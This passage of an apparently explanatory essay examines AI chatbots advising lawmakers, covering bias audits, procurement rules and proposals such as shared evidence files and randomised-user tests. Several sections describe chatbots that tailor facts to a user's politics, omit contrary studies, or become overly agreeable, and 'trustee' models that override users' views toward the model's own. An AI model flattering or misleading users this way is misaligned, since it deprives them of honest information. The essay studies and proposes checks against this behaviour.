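| Chance that Ito asks the chatbot | Figure the official gives her | Her estimate if she doesn't ask | Her estimate if she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 45% | – |
| 50% | 29% | 42% | 50% |
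| 100% | 15% | – | 45% |

If the official is sure whether Ito will ask the chatbot, the official can exaggerate by just enough that she ends up at 45. If not, no single figure works both when she asks and when she doesn't. With these weights, the official's expected loss is greatest when the chance that she asks is 60 per cent. The official counteracts the chatbot most when Ito trusts it moderately, because there is little to offset if she hardly trusts it, and exaggeration has no effect if she trusts it completely.

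The model assumes that Ito never suspects the official of adjusting the figure. A lawmaker who caught an official reporting 29 per cent when the trial found 45 would probably trust the next briefing much less, and the model leaves out this damage to the official's reputation.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment in which 69 people made an initial forecast about a municipal task, received advice and then made a final forecast. When participants had recommendations from both an organisation's AI and a personal one, they gave about a third of the weight to their own initial judgement, much as Ito does in the example. A simple adjustment that counteracted the personal AI's error made the final forecasts more accurate on average, though some error remained. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some participants didn't try and others tried but failed, so an adviser would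 find it hard to predict who had consulted it. The researchers set the adjustment themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often human advisers exaggerate in this way.

If officials do behave like this, sycophantic chatbots could make honest officials tailor their advice to each member too. Berg starts at 35 per cent, and his chatbot would tell him 25. With the same weights and an even chance that Berg asks the chatbot, the official would tell him that 61 per cent of the jobs were new, after telling Ito 29. Each member's chatbot and the official would distort the figure in opposite directions, and if the members compared the official's briefings, they would have good reason to distrust both. If the official had to give both members the same figure, the adjustments would cancel out and the best figure would be the trial's 45 per cent.

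## What developers and legislatures can change

A developer could require a chatbot to give every member the same facts, a rule that would also stop the official from exaggerating. The chatbot would tell anyone who asked about the trial's 45 per cent, the trial's weaknesses and the study that found only 20 per cent. It could still adapt its recommendation to each member's aims.

Developers could also vary the vocabulary for each lawmaker, though they might lose little by keeping it constant. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, review three experiments that compared AI-written political messages tailored to the reader with untailored ones. None found a significant difference in how much the messages changed people's attitudes. But explaining a bill is a different task from persuading someone, and familiar words may help a lawmaker follow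 the explanation.

OpenAI has adopted a version of this rule. According to its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), a model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay neutral however slanted the question. Anthropic has similar aims for its model Claude. According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it pursues them through standing instructions given to the model before each conversation and through training that rewards answers in line with traits such as discussing politics objectively. These aims cover Anthropic's own products, but customers who build on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, so a party's assistant could run on the same model without following these aims.

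### Hiding the member from the model

A model can't tailor its account of the evidence to a user it knows nothing about. A developer could therefore split the work between two copies of the model. The first would receive only the question, without Ito's name, party or past conversations, and would write a sheet of findings with figures and sources. The second would receive the sheet and Ito's stated aims, and advise her how to vote. The program would show her the unchanged sheet next to the recommendation, so she could see anything the second copy had left out.

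Loaded terms alone can change a model's answer, so in addition to removing her name, the program would have to replace "help for the long-term unemployed" or "handouts to employers" with the bill's number and a plain description.

The case for this design rests on theory and indirect evidence. The models in Fu and colleagues' study left out one side's arguments much less often when the prompt gave neither the user's politics nor the user's opinion, but still did so in 9 per cent of comments. Hiding both might therefore prevent most of these omissions, but not all.

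The design has two main drawbacks. The first copy can't use relevant facts about Ito, such as which industries employ people in her district, unless she adds them to the question. And every member gets the model's default account, which in most audits leans left on American politics. Hiding the user would then replace the members' differing slants with one they all share. Ito and Berg could at least discuss the same sheet, but neither would have a different account to check it against.

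### What the developers' own tests measure

OpenAI's test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. Another model scores the answers from 0 (best) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and the reasoning model o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors.

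OpenAI varied how heated the questions were and found that charged liberal questions caused more bias than charged conservative ones. Törnberg and Schimmel instead varied who was asking, and found the larger shift with conservative users.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any sign of political bias. The estimate covers answers on every subject, including recipes and homework. If one answer in a thousand responded to a slanted political question, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent could mean that 10 per cent of those answers were biased.

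Anthropic's test of even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A model scores well if it helps both sides with similar depth and similarly strong evidence. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick.

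A model can be even-handed in this sense and still give each user only one side. If Ito asks for the case for the wage bill and Berg asks for the case against it, the model passes if its two one-sided answers are equally thorough. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers, the highest share Anthropic reported.

Both companies used language models as graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of even-handedness judgements, while people in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, since they tend to make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

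The larger gap is that both tests vary the question but never the user. Neither gives the model a memory of the user, Anthropic's covers only single replies, and OpenAI's leaves out web search, where a system chooses its sources. A chatbot that read Ito's party from its notes and gave her a figure of 65 per cent new jobs, but gave Berg 25 per cent, could do well on both tests.

### Testing with randomly assigned users

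A tester can close that gap by sending the same question many times with the user's politics assigned at random. Some copies would include a stored memory that the user is a conservative member, some that the user is a progressive one, and some no memory at all. Because the question never changes, the grader doesn't have to decide whether two different essays are equally good. The system fails the test if its figure for new jobs varies more between groups than between repeated runs for the same user, or if it omits a study for only one group.

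Such a test requires few resources. Suppose a system omits a contrary study 9 per cent of the time for anonymous users and 20 per cent of the time for conservatives. A tester would need about 160 answers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise from 9 to 12 per cent would take about 1,600 per group.

Researchers already use this method to audit survey answers, so it has more evidence behind it than hiding the user does. But an invented member reveals less to the system than a real one who has used it for a year. A legislature could narrow the gap by building test profiles from members' public speeches and votes.

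### What US federal guidance requires

An executive order of July 2025 requires language models that US federal agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and be neutral and nonpartisan. Vought (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending.

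Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and get basic documents from the seller, such as a description of the model and its known risks. They may also ask for the system's standing instructions, the results of its bias tests and any changes a reseller has made. The office's instructions to agencies cover the executive branch, not Congress, and lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends them.

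Other parts of the government have interpreted the policy differently. The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it drops most of the language about unbiased AI and the ban on building in partisan judgements. Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government keeps the right to run its own bias tests. The Pentagon's guidance of 20 October stays closer to the original order. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that it treats the two principles as mandatory and supplies contract language for them.

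None of this guidance directly addresses whether a system gives different users different facts. Vought's example of a bias test is a pair of political prompts, the method that misses tailoring to the user. The order also allows developers to deliberately build in partisan judgements, but only if these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". If Ito asks for a conservative analysis, she has plainly prompted one, but it is less clear whether she has done so if the system remembers that she is a conservative.

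Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thinks this exception encourages companies to guess what users want. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* (2025), he points to an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. People who ask about politics may be undecided, angry or testing an argument, so a system that infers their wishes will tend toward agreement.

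Hall proposes that users choose a viewpoint openly, and built a prototype that gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of ideological ones. In research by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral.

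The menu has not been tested in an experiment, and Hall accepts that people may find it annoying or ignore it. Even if Ito used it, she would know that she had chosen a slanted answer, but not what the slant had left out. A safer menu would let her choose aims instead, such as how much weight to give public spending or employment, and the system would apply that choice to the same evidence everyone else gets.

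Consumer law might eventually cover some hidden tailoring. According to its announcement, the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 that a company may be deceiving customers if it steers its AI toward undisclosed ideological goals, because this may contradict what it tells or implies to them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the standard as the objectives that users request or reasonably expect. A member who asks for the best estimate of new jobs surely expects an honest one. But a company could reply that it had no ideological goal and that its training had merely rewarded agreement.

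### Mirroring a member or judging for her

Even if the facts an adviser presents are fixed, its developer must decide how far it should defer to the lawmaker it serves. Political theorists have long asked how far elected representatives should defer to their constituents. A *delegate* votes as constituents would, while a *trustee* votes for what he or she judges best for them.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared AI versions of the two roles. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 varied Americans, then had four models vote on policies on each person's behalf. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no. In one version it gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers added the scores up as

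U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee chose the option with the higher total.

Suppose the model predicts that the wage bill would give one of Berg's constituents a score of 40 for the first five years and 60 after that, while rejecting it would give a steady 55. The trustee votes no at α = 0.8 and yes at α = 0.9. The vote depends on the choice of α, which sets how much future years count, and on scores that the model has in effect made up.

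On five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and free trade, trustees that gave more weight to the long term moved toward the experts' position. Agreement with the experts rose from 68 to 87 per cent for Republican profiles. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. GPT-4o mini was an exception, largely because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

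On topics with no consensus, the trustees moved toward the view the model gave when it was not voting on behalf of anyone in particular.

| Invented voters | Delegate votes that matched the model's own view | Long-term trustee votes that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |

The drift was not universal. On raising the minimum wage, the match with the model's own view rose from 65 to 95 per cent for GPT-4o but fell from 36 to 28 per cent for Claude Sonnet. But overall, a trustee would overrule Republicans far more often than Democrats, and these models' own views on contested policies were mostly liberal.

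The voters were invented, so the experiment can't show that the trustees served anyone's real interests or that the delegates predicted real votes. All four models are also old. The pattern is still a reason not to let an adviser decide what a member ought to want. But a pure delegate would tell Ito what she already thinks about the wage bill, which doesn't help if she is wrong about the facts.

An adviser could follow the lawmaker's aims, as a delegate would, and use its own judgement on facts, as a trustee would. Hall recommends something close to this in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026). The system should take the user's values as declared, check factual claims independently, and say which disagreements are about evidence and which are about values. Evidence and values are sometimes hard to separate. For example, whether five years is long enough to judge a subsidy depends partly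 on how labour markets work and partly on how long the lawmaker is willing to wait for results. Fulay and colleagues did not test an adviser that combines the two roles.

### A loyal adviser or a common one

A legislature that pays for AI advice could give every member the same neutral system or let each member choose one tuned to their own politics. The arguments for each option rest mainly on theory.

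Ito can reasonably ask for an adviser that shares her aims. In Crawford and Sobel's model, only such an adviser can credibly tell her everything it knows. She may also need help with amendments, speeches and negotiations, and a common system that serves every member can't take her side. Members with few staff need this help most. A common system would also give power to whoever configures it. If the majority's leaders configured it, opposition members would depend on their opponents for advice. A supposedly neutral system that leans left by default would also serve some members better than others.

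The case for a common adviser is that a member's vote binds other people, so her colleagues and the public have an interest in whether she has the facts right, even if she would rather hear something else. One system is also easier to test than 101, and members who have read the same account can argue about the bill instead of about whose chatbot is right. But if they all rely on one model, they will share its mistakes.

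These arguments mostly concern different parts of the advice. Ito has a strong claim to an adviser's loyalty when it applies her aims to the evidence, but a weak one when it chooses which evidence she sees. A legislature could give all members the same account of the evidence and let each choose who advises them on how to respond. Advisers loyal to individual members could still do harm, as they did when accurate advice to each of three regions let a harmful bill pass.

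### A shared evidence file and opposed briefs

Before debate on a bill, a committee's staff could give members a common account of the evidence by publishing a file of the main studies, with each study's result, size and weaknesses. Members would instruct their advisers to work from the file. Any member could add a study, so nobody could shape the debate by controlling what the file included. Berg could then use the file to check what Ito told him, and in Mathis's model people share more of what they know when they can prove it.

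An adviser may not use everything in the file, since models sometimes leave out facts from the prompt. A simple program could list the studies in the file that an answer omits. The file would also take staff time, and an error in it would reach every member. No experiment described here tests such a file in a legislature, so the proposal rests on theory.

The chamber could also commission two briefs, one for the bill and one against, and let each side answer the other. In Krishna and Morgan's model, an opponent who can object keeps an expert honest. With AI systems, the more practical benefit is that one brief may include what the other omits. Suppose the brief for the wage bill omits an important contrary study 39 per cent of the time and the opposing brief omits it 9 per cent of the time. If the omissions are independent, both briefs miss the study 3.5 per cent of the time. If one model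 wrote both and always missed the same obscure studies, the rate could reach 9 per cent.

Two briefs take longer to read than one, and a hurried member may read only the one from her own side. Printing the strongest objection at the top of each brief would make it harder for her to miss the opposing argument. The case for paired briefs also comes from theory, though courts and committee hearings already use opposing human advocates.

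### Disclosure and a choice of suppliers

A member can correct for a slant only if she knows about it. Vought's list of documents would be a useful starting point for a legislature's own contracts. The supplier would disclose the system's standing instructions, its test results, and any changes a party or reseller had made. The member should also be able to see what the system remembers about her. A seven-day notice like the one in the General Services Administration's clause would warn her when an update might have changed the slant.

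Disclosing a system's standing instructions doesn't reveal what the model learned in training, and few members will read them. If the information goes to the whole chamber, Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model implies that members may also share less in debate, once everyone knows which way they lean. A legislature could avoid this by giving the details of a private system to the member and an independent parliamentary officer, and publishing only the test results.

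Buying AI advisers from several suppliers can reduce shared errors in the final vote, where they do the most damage. The evidence for this remedy is mixed, because models from rival companies often make the same mistakes. For Japan's 2026 election, Hall and Sho Miyazaki invented 36,300 voter profiles and asked models which party each voter should choose. Models from different companies overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although several other parties held similar positions on the issues tested. The party's newspaper is free to read online, while major newspapers have blocked AI companies' programs from collecting their articles. The models often classified the party's site as independent journalism.

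A second supplier would have added little in that case, because its system read the same free pages. A legislature would do better to test systems on past bills whose effects are known, choose suppliers whose systems are rarely wrong about the same bills, and pay for archives that are not freely available. That would cost more than a single contract, and each additional system would need its own security checks.

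### AI in group discussions

Legislatures could also use AI during discussions to serve the whole group instead of one member. This idea has more direct evidence than most of the proposals above, from experiments with ordinary citizens. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model suggested less hostile wording to Americans on opposite sides of the gun control debate. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and the conversations in which they did so improved in quality and in respect for the other side's right to disagree. In mixed groups of Afghan citizens, adding a language model led women to contribute a wider range of ideas.

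Another system took people's private written opinions and drafted a statement for the group to endorse. People preferred its statements to those written by humans, and their views moved toward the same side. A different method produces several statements instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee that together they represent the range of opinions in the group. That would suit a legislature better when members disagree about aims, because a single agreed statement could hide the disagreement.

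These experiments measured civility, participation and agreement, not whether groups made better decisions. Córdova and colleagues' AI facilitator helped groups find a correct answer, but the participants had no conflicting aims and no party line to follow. Designing a drafting system to win the widest endorsement would also favor drafts that leave out any figure one side disliked, which for the wage bill might be the share of jobs that were new.
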